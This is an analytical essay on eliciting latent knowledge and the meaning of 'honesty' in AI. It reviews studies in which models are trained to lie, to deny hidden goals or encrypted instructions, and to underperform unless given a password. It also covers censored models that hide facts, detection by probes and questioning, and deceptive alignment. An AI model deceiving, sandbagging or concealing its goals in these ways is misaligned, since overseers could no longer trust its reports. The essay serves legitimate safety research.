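In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison at Anthropic and named ELK as its theoretical basis. Following ELK, they did not let any technique use labelled examples of the lies under test or knowledge of what the models were hiding, because nobody would have these in the most important cases. The techniques could use data on unrelated subjects, and the researchers then checked whether the effect carried over.

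They used five settings, all built on Claude models.

| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | States a falsehood that suits its assigned role | It answers correctly without the pressure |
| Harm pressure | Picks the wrong multiple-choice answer when the user hints at a harmful purpose | It picks the right one when the question is neutral |
| Password lock | Does badly at maths unless the prompt contains a password | It solves the same problems with the password |
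| Secret side constraint | Follows an encrypted instruction and denies having one | It obeys the instruction |
| Auditing game | Denies a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scores its answers | It sometimes reveals the goal under prefill attacks or when writing as someone else |

The most effective technique was further training on honest answers. In one training example, a car-repair adviser has instructions to play down dangerous faults. A user asks whether it has any deceptive instructions, and in the target answer the adviser admits that it does. Training on such examples raised the average honesty rate from 27 to 52 per cent. Adding a prompt that calls for complete honesty raised it to 65 per cent.

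Quoting a conversation back to the model and asking whether it contained anything false was also a good way to catch lies, with an average AUROC of 0.82. This worked even on models trained specifically to lie, because that training had not taught them to defend the lie in a different context. For models trained to be honest, the average rose to 0.88.

Reading the model's internal activations did worse. An earlier study by other researchers had reported an AUROC of 0.964 for a probe on Llama 3.3 70B, trained on one set of lies and tested on another. The best that Wang and colleagues got from Claude Haiku 3.5 in a similar test was 0.816, and the probes did poorly on the auditing game, so they dropped the technique, though they warn that it might have done better with more work. They also found one internal feature of Haiku 3.5 that marked the correct multiple-choice answer. It detected every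 lie in the harm-pressure setting, where nothing else they tried did as well, so reading a model's internals can work better than other methods if researchers know which feature to read.

Honesty training was least effective in the auditing game, where it brought the honesty rate to 36 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for prompting alone. The hidden fact there is the model's own goal, and the researchers aren't sure how well the model understands it.

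Wang and colleagues count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false. The model doesn't have to intend to deceive, or actively represent the falsehood when it produces the statement. They chose this definition because it covers the falsehoods that one could in principle detect using only the model itself, so they seem more concerned with legibility than with sincerity.

### Models that somebody else trained to lie

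Secrets that researchers plant in a model may be unusually easy to find. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) therefore studied open models that Chinese companies had trained to censor politically sensitive subjects. When a user asks Qwen3 about damage to Uyghur cemeteries, it usually replies that such claims have no factual basis, but occasionally it describes the reports correctly.

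The researchers chose 90 questions on censored subjects and collected over 1,500 relevant facts from the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor them. They counted how many of these facts two Qwen3 models stated. The smaller model stated 26 per cent over ten ordinary answers to each question, and 73 per cent after honesty training. The training data was unrelated to the censored subjects, so the model must already have known the additional facts.

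The censored models were also good at detecting their own falsehoods. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a model its own answer but presented it as another system's, the model judged whether the answer was false nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini did. Probes did almost as well as the models themselves on the smaller model but worse on the larger one.

How the researchers asked made a large difference. When they asked the smaller model directly whether its last response had been inaccurate, it confessed more often after true answers than after false ones. Making the model write the user's message, which had worked very well on the planted secrets, gave worse results than no intervention. Filling the conversation with unrelated earlier exchanges made the models more truthful. Casademunt and colleagues suspect that some of the best techniques work by disrupting concealment, without making the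 model more honest. The two techniques they tried on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, also worked there, but no technique removed every falsehood.

### Did the models believe otherwise?

A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. Training might have changed its belief, or taught it to output "green" as a reflex. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive. For most of the families, it found only limited evidence that the models held beliefs contradicting what they said.

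A model's confession doesn't prove that it has misbehaved or has a hidden goal, either. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, a popular base for models deliberately trained to misbehave, about hidden goals and similar misbehaviour that nobody had trained into it. It falsely confessed on 17 to 27 per cent of the questions.

To get firmer evidence, they trained 13 models that mention the secret in their chain of thought, the working a model writes out before it answers, and then deny it in the answer. They also checked that the models used the secret in tasks that required it but included no questions about it. Then they compared four lie detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers. Random guessing would score 0.5.

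Two of the detectors were probes. One was a standard design, and the other, a follow-up probe, read the model's activations after the model was asked "did you lie?" A third detector asked the model unrelated yes-no questions and used the probabilities of its replies. On lies induced by a prompt, these three had median accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained lies, the standard probe fell to 0.52, the follow-up probe to 0.65 and the unrelated questions to 0.50. The fourth detector, a language model that read the chain of thought, still scored 0.82 on the trained lies. This detector had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose chain of thought revealed the secret.

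Before researchers can use a lie to test a detector, they have to show that the model believes the opposite, which is already a kind of lie detection. Test sets therefore contain only lies that researchers can already expose in another way. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other tools.

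Hopkins and colleagues met a related problem in a setting where a model sees worked examples with a star marking the right answer. When the star is then placed on a wrong answer to a new question, the model picks that answer and justifies it with reasons about the subject, without mentioning the star. The researchers labelled these explanations as lies, but they suggest that whatever writes the explanation may have no information about why the model chose the answer. If so, the model isn't hiding anything, and honesty training could not make it report the star. They did not examine the models' internals to check.

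Their other results are consistent with this suggestion but don't prove it. Asking worked better on large models, and Qwen3-235B detected its own lies almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99. Across model sizes, though, models detected lies more accurately when they judged a conversation as an outside reader than when they were asked whether they had lied themselves. Training a smaller model on the question "did you lie?" raised its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in its training data, but only to between 0.70 and 0.75 on other kinds.

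### Knowledge already in words

For language models, questioning the model has usually uncovered hidden knowledge better than reading its internals, provided that researchers ask in a way that its training to conceal didn't cover. But the hidden content was always something people could already express: a word, a gender, an instruction, or a historical fact. The coded instructions come closest to ELK because a person looking at the prompt can't read them, but they still decode into plain English.

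The researchers used questions whose answers they knew, since they could hardly have scored the results otherwise. This limits what the results can show about ELK. They show that developers can get a model to say what it is already able to say. The experiments did not involve the ontology mismatch that worries ARC, where a model thinks in unfamiliar terms and would first have to translate them.

Defenders of these methods can reply that translation may rarely be necessary for current models. These models learned mostly from human writing, and their overseers mainly want to know about things with ordinary names, such as whether a model ignored an instruction, cheated on a test or has a goal it isn't mentioning. In OpenAI's letter example, the model had already written in its reasoning that exact word counts would be hard to ensure and that it should approximate. If a language model planned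 the vault's defences in English, "cover the lens" might well appear in its notes. Honesty training could then be enough to make it report the tampering.

The experiment on censored models gives this reply some support, because the smaller model knew far more than it normally said and could say it in plain language. But the experiment can't show that *most* of what a model knows can be put into words. The 73 per cent is a share of facts that another language model had already stated, so it excludes any knowledge that can't be put into words. We also can't tell from the results whether the smaller model lacked the other 27 per cent of those facts, withheld them, or held them in a form it couldn't report.

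To estimate how much a model's reports leave out, researchers would have to find information that changes what the model does, then check whether any way of asking gets the model to report it. The starred answers are a small example. The star changed which answer the model picked, and anyone could describe it in one word, but the model's explanations didn't mention it.

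## How the problem came to be called one of honesty, and whether the word misleads

Christiano was writing about honest answers before ARC published the vault example in December 2021. In blog posts earlier that year, he imagined training one AI both to make money for him and to answer questions about the world. People would label only the questions they could answer reliably. He hoped the AI would learn to answer honestly but worried that it would instead learn to predict what a person would say.

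In one of Christiano's examples, an AI buys a stock because it expects a merger announcement, which it has inferred from a month of talks between executives. Christiano wanted the AI to report the expected announcement, and the talks too if it knew of them, rather than explain why it had bought the stock. He thought that if the AI used knowledge about the world to do its job well, it should also use that knowledge to answer questions well.

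Christiano's use of "honestly" included candour from the start, as did the Answer function in his notation. This is more than the word usually means, since a broker can be honest without disclosing a merger she knows about. In *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* (2021), the function's sample output for the question "Is there a cat in the room?" is "there was until recently, but it probably left just now". "Probably not" would also have been honest, but less useful to someone looking for the cat.

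### What honesty cost

The early posts measured the cost of honesty in bits. One bit is the information needed to halve a set of possibilities, so the number of bits needed to specify a model is a measure of its complexity. Christiano supposed, for illustration, that a model of the world takes N bits, where N is a trillion. The part that answers honestly takes another 10,000 bits, while a part that predicts human answers takes only 1,000:

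Honest model: N + 10,000

Predicting model: N + 1,000

The honest part is bigger because it needs rules for translating the AI's concepts into natural language. The predicting part needs hardly any such rules, because a good model of the world already represents people who speak the language, and the predicting part only has to look up what they would say. Training that favours simple models would therefore favour a model with the predicting part.

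Christiano's remedy was to make the honest part "pay for itself". The learning process would first specify both parts, along with half of the world model but none of the facts about how people answer questions. It would then fill in the other half on the condition that the two parts agreed on the training questions. Only about one in 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ of the possible models of people would use language in a way that made the two parts agree. The condition therefore supplies 10,000 bits that the second half would otherwise have to specify:

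(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

That only brings the two-part model level with the predicting one. To favour honesty, Christiano also proposed a second, more careful labelling process that would catch some of the first one's mistakes.

Hubinger's *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), which came out of work with Christiano, compares two models that share a world model and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it. One uses an "honest embedding", which converts the question into a logical statement and the answer back into English. The other uses a "mimicry embedding", which leaves the question as a string of characters and looks up what a human would answer.

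Hubinger found many ways for Christiano's proposal to fail. In one variant, the two parts must agree only on questions that people ought to understand. A world model whose people understand nothing meets this condition trivially, so the condition no longer forces the model to learn how people use language. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and considered it basically fatal to that variant.

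In this count, the 10,000 bits specify a dictionary that only the "honest" model has to contain. No further bits are added for sincerity.

### The argument in the comments

One reader of Christiano's posts objected that the difference between the two models was "massively underspecified" because Christiano had given no way to tell real answers from fake ones. The reader thought any "real" answer would ultimately be a human answer, since people set up the whole arrangement.

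Christiano replied that he didn't think anyone had a precise general definition of answering honestly. He often used simple examples in which the meaning was clear, and he thought everyone could see that honesty differed from imitating people, who can be mistaken or manipulated. In his example, a model answers "No one entered the datacenter" when someone did enter, took control of the surveillance logs and removed every trace of the visit. He was content to call that answer "wrong". If such answers were critical to a story about how an AI could cause a catastrophe, he would look for what made them wrong and try to design an algorithm that avoided it. He expected shared definitions to develop from work on concrete cases.

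The reader was not fully satisfied. Someone asking about a security breach might reasonably accept the answer "no one" even if an authorised employee had been in the building.

A second reader wondered whether the disagreement came from the word "honestly". This reader took Christiano to mean "answer questions appropriately to the best of your knowledge". Giving the answer a human would have given is a poor substitute for that, though training rewards it.

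The paraphrase has some advantages. "To the best of your knowledge" excludes silence and vagueness, which honesty permits, and it doesn't imply that a model that fails is lying. "Appropriately" covers the case of the authorised employee. But somebody has to judge which answers are appropriate, and the training labels already record such judgments. A human simulator's answers to the training questions match those labels, so they would be judged fully appropriate.

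Readers also asked how far honesty settles what a model should say. An open-ended question can have a huge number of honest answers. If the vault's owner asks where her diamond is, "not in the vault", "in a bag" and "a few streets away" might all be true and sincere. A model trained to match a person's reply has to choose the one the person would have chosen, which seems to require predicting the person. When someone raised a similar point about wording, Christiano answered that he would not train the model to imitate people's replies, and would penalise a reply only if it was unambiguously worse than another. ARC's success condition later took the same comparative form.

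Another reader asked about the state of the person whose answers the model might imitate. Nobody wants the answer Alice would give while being blackmailed, but it is harder to decide whether an honest model should also correct for mild anxiety, unusual optimism or slight distraction. ARC's narrow questions mostly avoid this difficulty, because Alice's mood doesn't affect whether a diamond is in a room.

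### What ARC kept and what it disclaimed

ARC's December report introduced the direct translator and the human simulator. It also made some earlier work obsolete, including *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, which now opens with a note saying so. "Honest" survived as another name for the direct translator, but it isn't in the report's title. Christiano and colleagues considered "narrow ontology identification" but chose "eliciting latent knowledge", which they thought would be more evocative for machine learning researchers. Their subtitle, "How to tell if your eyes deceive you", describes deception by the viewer's eyes.

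They also limited what the word committed them to. They wanted answers about the outside world, not about whether the AI was "lying". They listed defining "honesty" among the problems they were not working on, along with the incoherence of human values and the theory of counterfactuals. They expected some of these problems to come up anyway, but thought it much harder to solve one, or even to say what a solution should look like, before a concrete situation required it.

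In much of ARC's report, "honesty" means only direct translation. The clearest case is a footnote about penalising computation, where Christiano and colleagues concede that honesty may never be exactly the best policy for a reporter in training. They would be happy to show that it was a useful strategy, so that the reporter with the lowest loss at least contained instructions for direct translation, even if it sometimes did something else. They think this would deal with the hardest part of the problem, and they hope researchers could then extract the translator.

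In everyday terms, someone who works out the true answer and gives a different one is a liar. For ARC, a reporter that did this would be a big improvement on the human simulator, which never translates the predictor's knowledge into an answer.

Elsewhere the word "honest" is closer to its ordinary meaning. Christiano and colleagues compare ELK with deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training because it intends to seek power later. They argue that both problems require a way to favour an "honest" policy over another with the same loss. The quotation marks are theirs, and the comparison covers both a reporter that simulates a person and an AI that hides its aims.

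### Truth, belief and translation

Later writers described the wanted behaviour differently. By 2026, Friedl and colleagues had defined ELK as the problem of training an agent "to honestly report its beliefs". This definition is close to the ordinary sense of honesty and suits a formal treatment. But their agent shares its variables with its developers, so it doesn't need the translation that accounted for most of Christiano's 10,000 bits.

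In Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten, people want the AI to learn the rule "tell the truth". He imagines a language model that learns from answers marked right or wrong, including one that warns of a severe electric shock. The model might instead learn to give whatever answer would get the most votes on Quora, a question-and-answer website. A language model already answers in English, so this example doesn't raise the problem of translation either.

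The choice of description often makes no difference. If the predictor is right about the diamond, believes what it represents and shares the owner's concepts, then telling the truth, reporting its beliefs and translating its state all lead to the same answer. The descriptions are no longer equivalent if the predictor is wrong, if its state isn't a belief, or if it has no concept of a diamond.

AI developers use "honesty" to mean more than not lying, though they sometimes distinguish its parts. The passage written for Claude, for example, separates being "truthful" from being "forthright", while OpenAI's confession training rewards the two together.

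Anthropic's comparison of honesty techniques applies the word "honesty" both to models that lie about a hidden goal and to models that hide an ability. The researchers note that their best technique, training on honest answers, resembles what Anthropic already does. A developer can therefore truthfully say that it trains its models to be honest, even if none of that training teaches a model to translate a concept that people lack.

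### The missing premises

When one word covers all of this, a tempting argument goes as follows:

1. An honest AI does not lie.
2. An AI that does not lie would tell us if someone had tampered with the camera.
3. So making AI honest would solve ELK.

ARC does not argue this way, but many people have a similar hope. Christiano wrote in 2021 that he had been discussing alignment with machine-learning researchers for seven years. His impression was that a large fraction of the optimists expected to find a way to get sufficiently capable models to report their beliefs honestly, even on questions nobody could check.

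The argument depends on its second step, which needs several more premises. To illustrate them, suppose the share-price forecast of Christiano's stock-trading AI depends on a coming merger, but the AI answers "no" when its user asks whether the company is about to merge.

That answer is a lie only if the AI *believes* that there will be a merger. The AI might have learned that certain patterns of flights and hotel bookings precede a rise in the share price, without having anything that amounts to a belief about mergers. The answer would then be false but not dishonest, and the user would still not learn something the AI could in principle have told him.

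The belief also has to be able to affect what the AI says. The part of the AI that forecasts prices might represent the merger clearly without passing any of that information to the part that writes answers.

Even if the information gets through, the AI has to translate it correctly. Suppose it classifies deals by who ends up controlling which patents, and its nearest equivalent of "merger" excludes this deal. Its "no" would be sincere but misleading, like the English visitor's remark about her *caldo* soup.

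Finally, the AI must not be allowed to decline to answer. If it replied that it doesn't comment on individual companies, it would not be lying, but the user would learn nothing.

Each premise calls for different work. Rewarding admissions may make a model more candid, but it can't create a missing connection inside the network. A better connection doesn't help if it leads to the wrong words, and even perfect translation is useless if the model may decline to answer. The negative theorems of Friedl and colleagues concern another difficulty. Feedback may fail to produce an agent that reports its best guess even when there is nothing to translate.

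The second step holds if "honest" is used in ARC's sense, where an honest reporter is by definition one that translates the predictor's state and answers from the result. Such a reporter would reveal the tampering. But then the conclusion is only that we would solve ELK if we trained the reporter that ELK requires, which gives no reason to expect that training a model not to lie would produce one.

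The first step also becomes less secure in ARC's sense, because that sense allows answers such as "chance" for Bob's number and "yes" for miasma. These would usually be lies if a human expert who knew better gave them. So the argument looks convincing only if "honest" has its ordinary meaning in the first step and ARC's meaning in the second.

### The case for the word

A defender can fairly reply that this is a fault in the argument, not in ARC's terminology. Technical fields often give ordinary words a special meaning. In physics, a porter who stands still holding a suitcase does no work on it, and nobody takes this to mean that holding it requires no effort. ARC described its honest reporter as a translation between two Bayes nets, said what the reporter would answer in particular cases, and declined to offer a general theory of honesty.

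ARC also chose its cases so that most of the missing premises would hold. Christiano and colleagues list features that together would strongly suggest that a model knew its answer was worse than another. The model understands the question, relies on the relevant fact in its main task, and can answer correctly when people can check and doing so lowers its loss. The two answers are also very different, and in the case at hand the model's output scores much better in the real world than it would have if the wrong answer had been correct.

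The fake diamond fits this description well. If the predictor forecasts a convincing picture because the plan installs a fake, and it can discuss diamonds and fakes in ordinary language, it is natural to say that it knows "yes" is the wrong answer. One might still doubt that its state is fully a belief, or that the reporter has access to it. But ARC judges the whole trained model, and a model that stays silent can still fail because the condition compares its answer with better ones. In these cases, the word "honesty" does little to mislead.

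"Honesty" may even be the right word. A guide who knows a bridge is unsafe but tells walkers it is fine, because that is what they would conclude from looking at it, is dishonest in the ordinary sense. This is true even if he means them no harm and has only learned that people reward the answer they expect. The human simulator does much the same, at least if we count the predictor and reporter as one speaker.

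The comparison with human honesty has also suggested ways to train a reporter. Liars have to keep their stories consistent, so Christiano and colleagues consider comparing a reporter's answers across many inputs. For example, two plans might be almost identical, with tampering that is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A human simulator would report tampering only in the first, and people might find that pattern suspicious even if each answer looked reasonable by itself.

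They connect the idea to a result in computer science about "provers" that try to convince a weaker "verifier" of a claim. A single prover can plan a convincing false story. Two provers that cannot communicate don't know what the verifier has asked the other, so they can find it extremely hard to agree on a false story that fits every possible pair of questions. Honesty is therefore the best strategy for a much wider range of problems. Similarly, a reporter that doesn't know which other inputs people will check might need the least computation to answer honestly.

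ARC's counterexample is a reporter that learns to look consistent by whatever checks people can apply. The difficulty of looking consistent depends mostly on the human model of the world, so if the predictor is complicated enough, it might still be easier than translating. Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from watertight, and think some consistency check might give the translator a large advantage. The analogy with liars was useful, though it didn't produce a solution.

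This defence seems right about ARC's own report, but it is weaker for uses of the word elsewhere. A physics student who slips back into the ordinary meaning of "work" can correct herself with the formula she learned. ARC deliberately supplied no definition of honesty, so a reader who meets "honest" in a paper on ELK and again in a test of lying has no comparable way to correct himself. He may take a falling rate of lies as progress on translation, or make the opposite mistake and assume that a model must be scheming because a probe found something in its activations that it never mentioned.

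### "Faithful" and "direct"

Obvious substitutes for "honest", such as "faithful", are already in use. The Alignment Research Center's account of the prize entries describes the direct translator as "faithfully conveying what happened".

"Faithful" needs an object, and here it should be the predictor rather than what happened. The translator conveys what the predictor represents, which matches what happened only if the predictor is right. If a thief has fooled the predictor, a reporter can't be faithful both to the predictor and to what is actually in the vault. "Faithful to the predictor" also applies to probes and Activation Oracles without implying that they believe or assert anything.

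But a faithful account can be incomplete. Someone can translate one page of a letter faithfully when the bad news is on the next page. A reporter can also be faithful without answering the owner's question, or without answering at all, so the word "faithful" leaves out the candour that Christiano wanted when he asked to hear about the merger. It also loses the link with the guide at the bridge, which helps explain why a reassuring answer can be worse than none.

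"Direct" describes how a reporter gets from the predictor to its answer. The direct translator skips the human simulator's step of working out what a person would conclude from the plan and the video. "Direct" therefore distinguishes ARC's two reporters more exactly than "honest" does, without implying anything about belief or intention.

A direct route can still lead to the wrong answer. The useless map that turns every state of the Game of Life into an empty grid doesn't go through anyone's opinion, and a dictionary full of mistakes can be as direct as a good one. Only the word "translator" implies getting the meaning right. A newcomer also can't tell from "direct" why the owner should care. The word suits a tidy Bayes net better than a network whose knowledge is spread across several inner models, where there may be no single route to describe.

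For technical purposes, "direct translator" is probably the best name. "Faithful to the predictor" can describe what makes its answers good, with a separate requirement that it answer as fully as it can. "Honest" can then keep its ordinary meaning, for cases where there is good evidence that a model believes one thing and asserts another. These terms are clumsier than a single word, and they don't immediately convey that someone is relying on the answer and could be betrayed by it.
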